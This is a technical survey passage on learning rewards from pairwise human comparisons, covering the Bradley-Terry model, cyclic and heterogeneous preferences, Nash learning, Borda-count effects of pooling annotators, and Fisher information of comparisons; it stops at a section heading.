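Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of from an assumption about people. Let P(x, y, y′) be the frequency with which a record contains prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. Whatever process produced the records, they imply a choice probability for each pair that appears,

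P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

Some reward reproduces all these probabilities exactly when there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that appears. The reward is then log h. This is the cycle condition in another form, since the left side is the odds of choosing y over y′, and the ratios on the right multiply to 1 around any cycle.

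Pukdee and colleagues prove that the condition holds if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

For example, suppose the rejected response is equally likely to be A, B or C, and the chosen response is A, B or C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, respectively. Records with A chosen and B rejected are 2.72 times as common as the reverse, which corresponds to A having a reward 1 higher than B.

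A developer can arrange this by taking the chosen responses from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak model. The Bradley-Terry model then fits exactly, but the reward measures how the two models' answers differ, and nobody has judged whether those differences are improvements. If the strong model opens 10% of its answers with a particular greeting, the weak model does so in 2%, and the answers don't otherwise differ, the greeting adds log 5, or 1.61, to the reward compared with a feature that is equally common in both models' answers.

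Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if a reward reproduces the choice probabilities, some dataset whose winners and losers are drawn independently has the same probabilities. In the actual dataset, the loser may still depend on the winner, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and people who follow the model compare all pairs equally often. Then C loses to A 0.92 times as often as D does, but loses to B only 0.83 times as often as D does.

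Dependence between chosen and rejected responses is at most a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a dataset where each chosen response is an edited version of the rejected one. If the edited version always wins, the probability of choosing it is 1, which no finite reward difference can produce.

### Training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model

When no reward fits the data, training still produces one. Let w_ij be the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, p_ij the true probability of choosing i, and q_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) the model's prediction. With unlimited data, this pair contributes

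w_ij [−p_ij log q_ij − (1 − p_ij) log(1 − q_ij)]

to the average loss. The bracket equals a term that depends only on p_ij, reflecting the unavoidable randomness of the choice, plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(p_ij, q_ij) = p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij) + (1 − p_ij) log((1 − p_ij) / (1 − q_ij)).

Training therefore minimises the sum of w_ij D(p_ij, q_ij) over all pairs. Pukdee and colleagues describe the result as a projection, in which training finds the probabilities closest to the true ones among those the Bradley-Terry model allows, weighting each pair by how often people compare it. The divergence D is zero only when the prediction is exact, so every D can be zero at once if the model is true, and the weights then don't affect the answer. If the model is false, no rewards can match every pair, and the weights determine which pairs it predicts well.

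Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives

Σ_j w_ij (q_ij − p_ij) = 0

for each option i. The fitted model predicts each option's total number of wins correctly, even if it is wrong about every pair. If people compare all pairs equally often, the options' rewards are in the same order as their average win rates, since an option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against the field.

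In the cycle described earlier, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 60% of the time each. If the data contain equal numbers of the three comparisons, each option wins half the time, so the model gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares C with A, the model fits the other two pairs exactly, with a reward difference of 0.41 for each. It then ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that people prefer A to C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. The table shows the results between and beyond these two cases.

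| Comparisons of C with A, for each comparison of A with B or B with C | Reward of A minus reward of C | Predicted preference for A over C (true value 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.16 | 46% |

Leaving out the pair A and B instead would put B first, and leaving out the pair B and C would put C first. Whoever decides which pairs people see can therefore make any of the three responses rank first without changing anyone's preferences. Training the policy can magnify the effect. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, the rewards from the first row give a policy that produces A 98% of the time, although people prefer C to A.

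Developers rarely choose pairs with this in mind. They usually sample responses from a language model, so the weights depend on which responses that model tends to produce together. If they later collect comparisons of a newer model's responses, the reward may change even if the people and their preferences stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They used 16 items as both prompts and responses, generated true rewards with a small neural network, and drew comparisons from the Bradley-Terry model. For a second dataset, they shifted the choice probabilities around cycles of three responses, so that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A slightly more often than before. These shifts leave each response's total wins unchanged, so the best-fitting rewards stay the same, but no reward can reproduce the new probabilities.

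With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 0.066 for the misspecified data and 0.028 for the original data. With only 128 comparisons, the errors were 0.102 and 0.069. At the largest size, the typical error in the rewards was similar for the two datasets, at 0.073 and 0.098, and the difference could be due to chance in five runs. More data brought the rewards to their target in both cases, but part of the error in the probabilities remained. The result for the rewards depends on the experiment's use of cycles that do not change the best-fitting rewards. The same paper shows that training approaches its target at a speed that depends on how well separated the rewards are and how well the comparisons cover the pairs of interest.

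The projection also depends on how one measures closeness. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines rewards whose differences are closest to the log-odds in squared error, with all pairs weighted equally. In the earlier example, where people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 73.1% of the time each, this gives gaps of 0.67 between A and B and between B and C, where maximum likelihood gave 0.68. The two definitions give the same gaps when the Bradley-Terry model is true. Frauen and colleagues also consider scores that don't refer to the model, such as the average win rate against every other option. They stress that no definition is best for all purposes, so when the model is false, one has to choose what the score should mean.

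### Models that can represent cycles

The most direct way to represent cycles is to drop the reward and train a network that takes both responses as input and outputs a choice probability. This network can fit any preferences, but comparing 500 candidate responses with one another requires running it on 124,750 pairs, whereas a reward model needs only 500 runs, one per response.

The general preference model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced, avoids most of this cost. The network reads each response once and outputs a list of numbers instead of a single reward. In the simplest version there are two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

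x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the two choice probabilities add up to one. If y is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The pairs of numbers for A, B and C can instead be drawn as arrows of length 0.68 from a common point, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each step around the cycle then has log-odds of 0.41, which reproduces the 60% preferences.

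This version can't represent a fourth response, D, that beats all three. The arrows of all the responses D beats must lie within the half-turn on one side of D's arrow, and three arrows spread evenly around a circle can't fit within a half-turn. Longer lists of numbers can solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there is a cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member. This is a serious defect because a cycle among mediocre answers shouldn't prevent the model from recognising a clearly better one.

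Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward difference to the general preference model's score. They rely on a theorem that any table of log-odds splits uniquely into a transitive part, which is a difference of rewards, and a cyclic part, which averages to zero for each response. In the example with three preferences of 73.1%, all three log-odds are 1. The transitive part is 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33, and the cyclic part is 0.33, 0.33 and −0.33. The rewards in the transitive part are the least-squares rewards that Frauen and colleagues define. They depend on how the responses are weighted, and the theorem weights all responses equally.

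Huang and colleagues' training procedure doesn't guarantee this split, which requires the lists of numbers to average to zero. They assume this but don't enforce it, so some of the overall ranking could end up in the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the combined model improved accuracy by 1.23% and did especially well on questions with several equally good answers. A gain of this size doesn't show that human preferences are cyclic, because the extra numbers also make the model more flexible.

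More flexible models also need more data. Without any restriction, 100 options have 4,950 separate probabilities to learn. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) studies models of the same general form as the two-number example, where a short list of numbers per option determines the whole table of log-odds. Lee and Chen prove that their estimator achieves the best possible rate of error for such tables even when people compare only a small share of the pairs. Their intended application is mainly games that involve several skills or strategies, where cycles are common. It is less clear how many numbers per response human judgements of text would need.

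### Nash learning

Without a reward, developers need another objective for training the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes to look for a policy that no other policy beats. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The goal is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

This is a game in which each player picks a policy and wins when people prefer its response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy. Because the game is the same for both players, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. If one response beats all others, the equilibrium policy always produces it. In the cycle of 60% preferences, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time.

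The equilibrium can favour a different response from the one with the highest fitted reward. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. If each pair is compared equally often, A has the highest Bradley-Terry reward because it wins 65% of its comparisons, while C wins 50% and B 35%. The equilibrium produces C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth each. A policy that always produces A would lose 60% of the time to one that always produces C, whereas no policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time on average. But the equilibrium sometimes produces B, only because B beats C, even though people prefer A to B 90% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over responses, so it gives little benefit to someone who asks a single question and receives B.

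The equilibrium doesn't depend on how often people compare each pair, provided that the preference model has learned every probability correctly. In practice the model has to guess the probabilities for pairs that nobody compared. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) therefore keeps the KL penalty, for the same reason as in ordinary RLHF. The game becomes

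max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π′, π_ref),

where KL is the average log-ratio from the usual penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. Each response's probability is then proportional to

π_ref(y) e^(P(y ≻ π)/β),

which is the exact solution from ordinary RLHF with the win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward.

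Because a win rate can't exceed 1, Nash learning gives less credit for exceptional answers than reward maximization does, even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. In the earlier example, one model always gives a good answer (reward 1), while the other gives an excellent answer (reward 5) 22% of the time and a weak one (reward 0) otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, but people would prefer its answer only 43% of the time, so Nash learning favours the first. Neither objective is wrong, but replacing the reward with a win rate changes the developers' goal as well as allowing for cyclic preferences.

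Training is also more complicated. In the basic method, the policy produces two responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first, and the policy takes a gradient step with this probability as the reward. Because each response is compared with another from the same policy, its expected reward changes as the policy changes. People could supply the preferences directly, which would avoid errors in the preference model, but they would have to judge new pairs throughout training.

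### A single reward as an approximation

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss. Fang and colleagues mention a more specific argument, that the Bradley-Terry table has the largest total entropy of all tables of choice probabilities that give each option the same average win rate. It therefore adds as little information as possible beyond those averages. If average win rates are what developers care about, and people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward is a reasonable summary even when preferences are cyclic.

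Xu and colleagues' results on ranking language models support this defence. The usual procedure compares every model with one fixed baseline. The comparison graph is then a star with no cycles, so a Bradley-Terry model fits it perfectly. However, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. When Xu and colleagues instead compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry rewards to the results, the ranking agreed better with one based on human votes. The Spearman rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation, a stricter measure based on the order of each pair, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

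The judge had cyclic preferences on some prompts, but comparing all pairs let the violations average out. Reward models used for training usually don't benefit from this averaging. They have to score individual responses to individual prompts, where Xu and colleagues found most of the cycles, and their data contain only one or a few pairs per prompt. Adding more prompts doesn't help if the sampling procedure keeps leaving out the same kinds of comparison. Having people compare all three pairs among three responses, for at least a sample of prompts, would reduce the dependence on which pair happened to be chosen. Repeating these comparisons would also show how far people's preferences depart from the cycle condition.

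## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

Pooled choices can violate the cycle condition even if every person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose three equally large groups compare A, B and C. The rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 in the first group, 0, 2 and 1 in the second, and 1, 0 and 2 in the third. Each group has an ordinary ranking, but when their choices are pooled, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 52.7% of the time.

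The violation can occur even when everyone ranks the responses in the same order. If half the people give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them 6, 3 and 0, the pooled log-odds are 1.67 for A over B and for B over C. The Bradley-Terry model then requires log-odds of 3.34 for A over C, but the actual figure is 2.74. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't in general represent a mixture of several.

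Most reward models learn from the combined choices of many annotators, and as *PEBS* (2026) points out, the standard likelihood drops the information about who made each choice. It treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgement. The findings of *Diverging Preferences* challenge this assumption.

### An average of sigmoids is not the sigmoid of the average

Suppose 70% of people have a reward difference of +1 between two responses, and 30% have a difference of −4. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response is

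0.7 σ(1) + 0.3 σ(−4) = 0.512 + 0.005 = 0.517.

The log-odds are 0.07, so the fitted reward is slightly higher for the first response. But the mean reward difference is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so the mean reward is higher for the second. A single person with that difference would choose the first response only 37.8% of the time.

The two answers differ because the sigmoid flattens at its ends. People with a difference of −4 already choose the second response 98.2% of the time, so a stronger preference could hardly change their choices. Even if their difference were −100, the pooled probability of choosing the first response would be 0.512, and that response would still get the higher fitted reward.

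The sigmoid is almost straight for small differences, so the problem nearly disappears. If we divide both differences by ten, the pooled probability is 0.488 and its log-odds are −0.048, close to the mean difference of −0.05.

### The pooled fit follows the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies data with hidden context, which it defines as anything that affects a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. It proves that when people compare all pairs equally often, the pooled fit ranks options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average win rate from the previous section, which is the average chance that a randomly chosen person prefers that option to another one. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives each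 candidate one point for every candidate they rank below it.

If each person always chooses the option they value more, the Borda count replaces a person's reward for an option with the share of other options that the person ranks below it, then averages these shares over people. It ignores how much more a person values one option than another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show when the Borda count and the mean reward rank options in the same order. Each person's reward for an option is the population mean for that option plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent between options and have the same distribution for every option, the two orders match under a mild further condition, which Thurstone's Gaussian noise satisfies.

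The condition fails if some options divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but training on everyone's pooled comparisons makes the assistant mention it less.

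The Borda count can go wrong even when the majority agrees with the mean. The table shows an example from the same paper, again with people who always choose the option they value more.

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean reward | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, which matches the order of their mean rewards. But B has a higher Borda count than A because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward of 1.03, B 1.17 and C 0.

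A method that follows the majority in each pair would rank these options correctly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose one that replaces the usual loss with a classification loss when combining people's choices. They prove that it recovers the order of the mean rewards under what they call mild assumptions. In simulations with artificial personas, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. However, it would still favour the first response in the 70–30 example, because the majority does.

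### The other responses in the dataset affect the ranking

A response's Borda count also depends on its competitors. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses. One group's rewards for the responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. The mean rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response is best on average. If the first two responses appear equally often and the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the pooled fit also gives the second response the highest reward. If the third makes up 4%, the first response gets the highest reward.

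When all three responses are sampled equally often, the fit again gives the first response a higher reward than the second. Halving all reward differences inside the sigmoid makes every annotator's choices noisier, and the fit then ranks the second response above the first, matching the order of their mean rewards.

The Borda count can also favour an option that few people like best. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest mean reward but the highest Borda count. Their average win rate is only 50.3%, against 49.8% for each of the other two, but a policy with a weak enough KL penalty would still produce mostly medium summaries.

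Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the share of each group that gave each of the four answers. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, though it was each group's second or third choice. The last answer, "not at all likely", had the highest mean reward. A moderate change in how often each answer served as the alternative also changed the Borda winner. Because respondents answered a survey question rather than comparing pairs, the result depends on the model that turned their answers into rewards.

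### Why anonymous single comparisons hide the groups

The pooled fit doesn't give the mean reward, and for a single pair, no other method could recover it from the same data. If 40% of people had a reward difference of +4 and 60% had −1.34, the pooled probability would again be 0.517, but the mean difference would be about +0.8 instead of −0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no method can always recover even the order of the mean rewards from pooled comparisons.

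Comparing more pairs doesn't reveal the groups either. Suppose 60% of people like long answers and 40% dislike them equally strongly, so that a given pair has a reward difference of d for the first group and −d for the second. The pooled probability of choosing the longer answer is

0.6 σ(d) + 0.4 σ(−d) = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(d),

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). Now suppose that only 20% of people like long answers and the other 80% don't care about length. The pooled probability is

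0.2 σ(d) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 + 0.2 σ(d).

The two populations give the same probability for every value of d, so no number of pairs, or of comparisons per pair, can distinguish them. A developer can't learn from these comparisons whether long answers annoy 40% of users or none.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the general result with a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. People then choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, whatever those preferences are. Saravanan, Salla and Kota, in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that an even split may also reflect passing whims, or ties that the interface forced people to break. They prove that anonymous binary choices still identify the overall direction of preference on each question.

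### The ICML 2026 demonstrations

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that this problem applies to RLHF in general. When groups have conflicting preferences, it argues, no amount of pooled pairwise data can determine both the groups' sizes and their preferences.

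Both of its demonstrations use a Bradley-Terry model with two groups that have opposite preferences over five attributes of a response. In the first, where the groups conflict strongly, the single fitted reward gives nearly zero weight to every attribute, so it predicts close to 50% for every pair. Its mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled choices but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. If these are errors in choice probabilities, the typical error is about 9 percentage points for the pooled choices and 25 within a group.

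In the second demonstration, the error within groups rises from 1.08 to 4.32 times the pooled error as the difference between groups increases from 0 to 3. A developer who checks a reward model only on pooled held-out data would therefore miss most of the error when the difference is largest.

The data are artificial, so the results don't measure how large the problem is among real annotators. The demonstrations also show only that fitting a single reward misrepresents the groups. The claim that no method could recover the groups depends on proofs like the one by Chidambaram and colleagues.

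The position paper asks researchers who claim to serve diverse users to disclose which subgroups their data contain, what they infer about each one's preferences, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on prior assumptions about the mixture.

### What annotator labels add

If developers record each annotator's group, they can fit a separate reward for each group. In the 70–30 example, they would see that the groups choose the first response 73.1% and 1.8% of the time, and infer reward differences of +1 and −4. They could then calculate the weighted mean of −0.5 or combine the groups' rewards in another way. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) recommends this separation because it makes the choice of how to weigh people's preferences explicit. It analyses policies that maximise the parties' average welfare, the welfare of the worst-off party, or Nash welfare,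 which is based on the product of the parties' welfare.

Shirali and colleagues object that only a weighted average gives a well-defined answer, because comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant. Suppose one group gives two responses rewards of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. If we add 5 to the second group's rewards, the lowest rewards for the two responses are 2 and 0, so the first response is better for the worst-off group. If we add 5 to the first group's rewards instead, the lowest rewards are 0 and 1, so the second response is better. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid the problem by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how far its reward falls short of what its own best policy would achieve, so the constant cancels.

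Labels don't put the groups' rewards on a common scale, because a group that judges more consistently appears to care more. If the minority in the 70–30 example cared no more than the majority but judged four times as consistently, the true differences would be +1 and −1, and the mean would be +0.4. Anyone who averages the fitted rewards assumes that equally consistent groups have equal stakes.

Individual annotators, unlike groups, may each provide too few comparisons to estimate a separate reward. The usual statistical remedy is partial pooling, which *PEBS* applies to reward models. Partial pooling estimates an effect for each annotator but pulls the estimate towards the population average, more strongly for annotators with little data. It requires a stable identifier for each annotator, but not their group.

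### Several comparisons from each person

Even two choices from the same person can reveal disagreement that single choices hide. If each person in the two populations with different views on long answers compares two pairs with d = 4, people in both populations choose the longer answer 59.6% of the time. But in the population split 60–40, people make the same choice both times in 96% of cases, because nearly everyone has a firm preference. In the population where 80% are indifferent, people make the same choice both times in only 59% of cases.

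Determining each person's whole reward takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, one person's choice probabilities determine all the weights only when the pairs differ in as many independent ways as there are features. A realistic reward model would require a very large number of comparisons from each person.

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's objective can be corrected for disagreement among annotators, but only approximately, if each comparison comes with another by the same annotator. If every type of user labels every pair, there is a loss that converges to the best policy for the mean reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this kind can use the remaining pairs and still converge to that policy. Using all the data therefore requires separate reward models, which take more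 compute to train and more space to store.

### One choice among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a less demanding solution, asking each person once for the best of three responses. They rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each person chooses among three or more options according to the multi-option form of the Bradley-Terry model, the choices determine the whole distribution of weights in the population. The theorem also requires that the responses' features vary freely around zero, that the responses people see not depend on their preferences, and that very large weights be rare enough.

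A third option helps distinguish the two populations. When the choice is between one long answer and two short ones, with the same reward difference of 4, people who like length choose the long answer 96.5% of the time, people who dislike it 0.9% of the time, and indifferent people a third of the time. The long answer's share is therefore 58% if 60% of people like length and 40% dislike it, but 46% if 80% are indifferent and the rest like length. The shares differ because an indifferent person's chance of choosing the long answer is no longer the average of the chances for a person who likes length and one who dislikes it, as it is with two options.

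This identification depends on Luce's choice axiom. If the two short answers are nearly identical, like the red and blue buses, an indifferent person might choose the long answer half the time instead. The long answer's share would then be about 59% or 60% in both populations, so the choices would barely distinguish the two populations.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases describing behaviour. The algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating the probability that each user belongs to each type and training one policy per type with these probabilities as weights. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, the best policy's accuracy for the opposite personalities rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, but for the third personality it fell from 65.1%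 to 63.4%. Training on a large dataset with the true labels gave 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite personalities, so a large gap remained even though choices among three make the types identifiable in principle.

Developers who collect rankings of several responses may already have the information needed to distinguish groups with different preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers often convert such rankings into pairwise labels. If they then pool the pairs without recording which came from the same ranking, they lose that information.

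### Assumptions about the mixture

Structural assumptions can replace some of the missing data, but limiting the number of groups isn't enough, because both populations in the example about length contain exactly two. Assuming that everyone cares about length equally would rule out the indifferent group and determine the 60–40 split, but the comparisons provide no evidence for that assumption.

We can estimate the mean reward without identifying the groups if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and everyone has the same noise. To do this, we use pairs that differ only slightly, where the sigmoid is nearly straight. In the 70–30 example, if we shrink the feature differences to a tenth of their size, the log-odds of choosing the first response are −0.048. Multiplying by ten gives −0.48, close to the true mean of −0.5. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because that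 proof allows any rewards. However, people would choose the first response 48.8% of the time, and it would take about 13,000 comparisons to distinguish this reliably from an even split. This method also assumes that people respond to tiny differences exactly as the model predicts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume instead that each response's reward has its own distribution across hidden contexts. One version of their method gives each response a mean and a spread, using the same normal formula as the variance-aware model described earlier. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They relabelled half the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt no longer revealed the criterion. The response explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53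 for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden criterion.

It also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each response by a very low quantile of its estimated reward distribution reduced this to 20% with a normal distribution and 13% with a more flexible one, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But the method draws the rewards of two responses independently, so it can't represent that someone who likes one long answer probably likes others. It can therefore show where people disagree, but not which groups they form.

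### Borda count as a voting rule

The Borda count is arguably a respectable way to settle disagreements, because it gives every annotator the same influence, however intense their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues grant that this may be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that, among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be calculated from pooled pairwise percentages.

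In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose option i over option j with probability σ(a(r_i − r_j)). They show that for a = 5, the Borda winner's mean reward is always at least 16% of the best option's. No rule can guarantee more than about 39% when there are many options and each person makes one comparison. For example, suppose 9.2% of people give option X a reward of 1 and everything else 0, while the others give X 0 and everything else 0.04. Each option in every pair is then chosen 50% of the time, although X's mean reward is 2.5 times as high as any other option's. Nash learning achieves the 39% guarantee. RLHF's guarantee can become far worse when a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference model.

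The main objection is that developers adopt the Borda count without deliberately choosing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule, whether or not developers intend it. The Borda count can reject an option that beats every other by majority vote, as it did with A in the table. People can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A in that example claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop from 65% to 35%, and A would win.

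The defence also applies only to balanced comparisons. In an election, all voters consider the same list of candidates. In RLHF, the resulting rule weights each opposing response by how often the sampling procedure produces it, which is harder to defend than the Borda count.

Developers could instead learn the pairwise choice probabilities and choose a rule afterwards. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled percentages are also enough to apply the Copeland rule. This rule counts how many other options each option beats by majority, and it would choose A in the table. Pooled percentages don't determine the mean reward, so a developer who wants to maximise it has to collect more than anonymous pairwise choices or rely on assumptions about how people differ.

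## How much one comparison reveals about a reward difference

Even if one reward describes everyone's choices exactly, we have to estimate it from a limited number of comparisons, and how much we learn from each one depends on how much the two options differ in reward. A comparison reveals the most about the size of that difference when the options are closely matched. A choice between an excellent answer and a terrible one shows which is better but almost nothing about how much better.

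### Fisher information

Statisticians measure the contribution of an observation by its Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-likelihood. Let d be the reward difference between i and j, and p = σ(d) the probability of choosing i. If the person chooses i, the log-likelihood is log p, and its slope with respect to d is 1 − p. If the person chooses j, the log-likelihood is log(1 − p), with slope −p. The two outcomes have probabilities p and 1 − p, so the Fisher information is

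p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The Fisher information that one comparison gives about the reward difference d equals the slope of the sigmoid at d. A small change in d noticeably changes how people choose where the sigmoid is steep, but even a large change barely affects their choices where it is flat.

Fisher information adds up over independent comparisons. After N comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly 1/√(Np(1 − p)), so a standard error of ε requires

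N = 1 / (ε² p(1 − p)) = (e^d + e^(−d) + 2) / ε²

comparisons. The last column of the table concerns an easier task, finding out which option is better by majority vote.

| Reward difference | How often people choose the better option | Comparisons for a standard error of ε | The same for ε = 0.5 | Comparisons for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4/ε² | 16 | – |
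| 0.1 | 52.5% | 4/ε² | 16 | about 1,080 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1/ε² | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5/ε² | 38 | 3 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150/ε² | 600 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000/ε² | 88,000 | 1 |

When the reward difference is large, nearly all the information about it comes from upsets, the rare comparisons in which someone chooses the worse option. The standard error of the estimated difference is then about one divided by the square root of the number of upsets. Four upsets give a standard error of about 0.5, whether they occur in 600 comparisons or 88,000.

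Careless answers also produce upsets, so they make large reward differences especially hard to measure. For a curve other than the logistic, the Fisher information is the curve's squared slope divided by p(1 − p). If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and we know this rate, measuring a difference near 0 takes 4.9/ε² comparisons instead of 4/ε². For a difference of 5, the number rises from 150/ε² to about 1,500/ε², and for a difference of 10, from 22,000/ε² to about 28 million/ε².

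A flatter curve can also make large reward differences easier to measure, though it makes small ones harder. If annotators notice only a fraction a of the difference d, the log-odds are ad, and Xing shows that the information in one label is a²p(1 − p). With a = 0.1, a difference of 10 has log-odds of only 1, so people choose the worse option often enough that about 510/ε² comparisons are sufficient. This works only if we know a, which we can't learn from the choices alone.

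Intermediate options reduce the number of comparisons needed to estimate a large reward difference. With several options, the Fisher information is a matrix that Fang and colleagues describe as a weighted version of the comparison graph. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives each edge a weight proportional to the number of comparisons times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of the two options is preferred. Along a chain of options, the variances of the estimated differences add. If two options differ in reward by 10 and a chain connects them in steps of 1, estimating the difference with a standard error of ε takes about 510/ε² comparisons in total between neighbours, against 22,000/ε² between the two ends.

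If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an even split can reveal nothing about the weights, as it does when both responses have identical features. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to choose comparisons for reward models, therefore recommends pairs whose features differ widely but whose choice probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1. With a single feature, the information about its weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in the feature. This is largest at a reward difference of about 2.4, where people choose the better response 92% of the time.

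### The curvature constant

The curvature constant, κ, is one divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward differences that occur. If the reward range is R_max,

κ = e^(R_max) + e^(−R_max) + 2,

which is 9.5 for a range of 2, 150 for a range of 5 and about 22,000 for a range of 10. It also converts errors in probability into errors in reward. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the choice probability changes the estimated reward difference by 0.004 near an even split, but by about 0.15 near a difference of 5.

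κ describes the pair that is hardest to measure, so a dataset of mostly close pairs can be much more informative than κ suggests. Guarantees that must cover every possible pair often contain κ and so grow exponentially with the reward range, although a learner that chooses its pairs well can avoid this.

### Measuring a difference and finding the order

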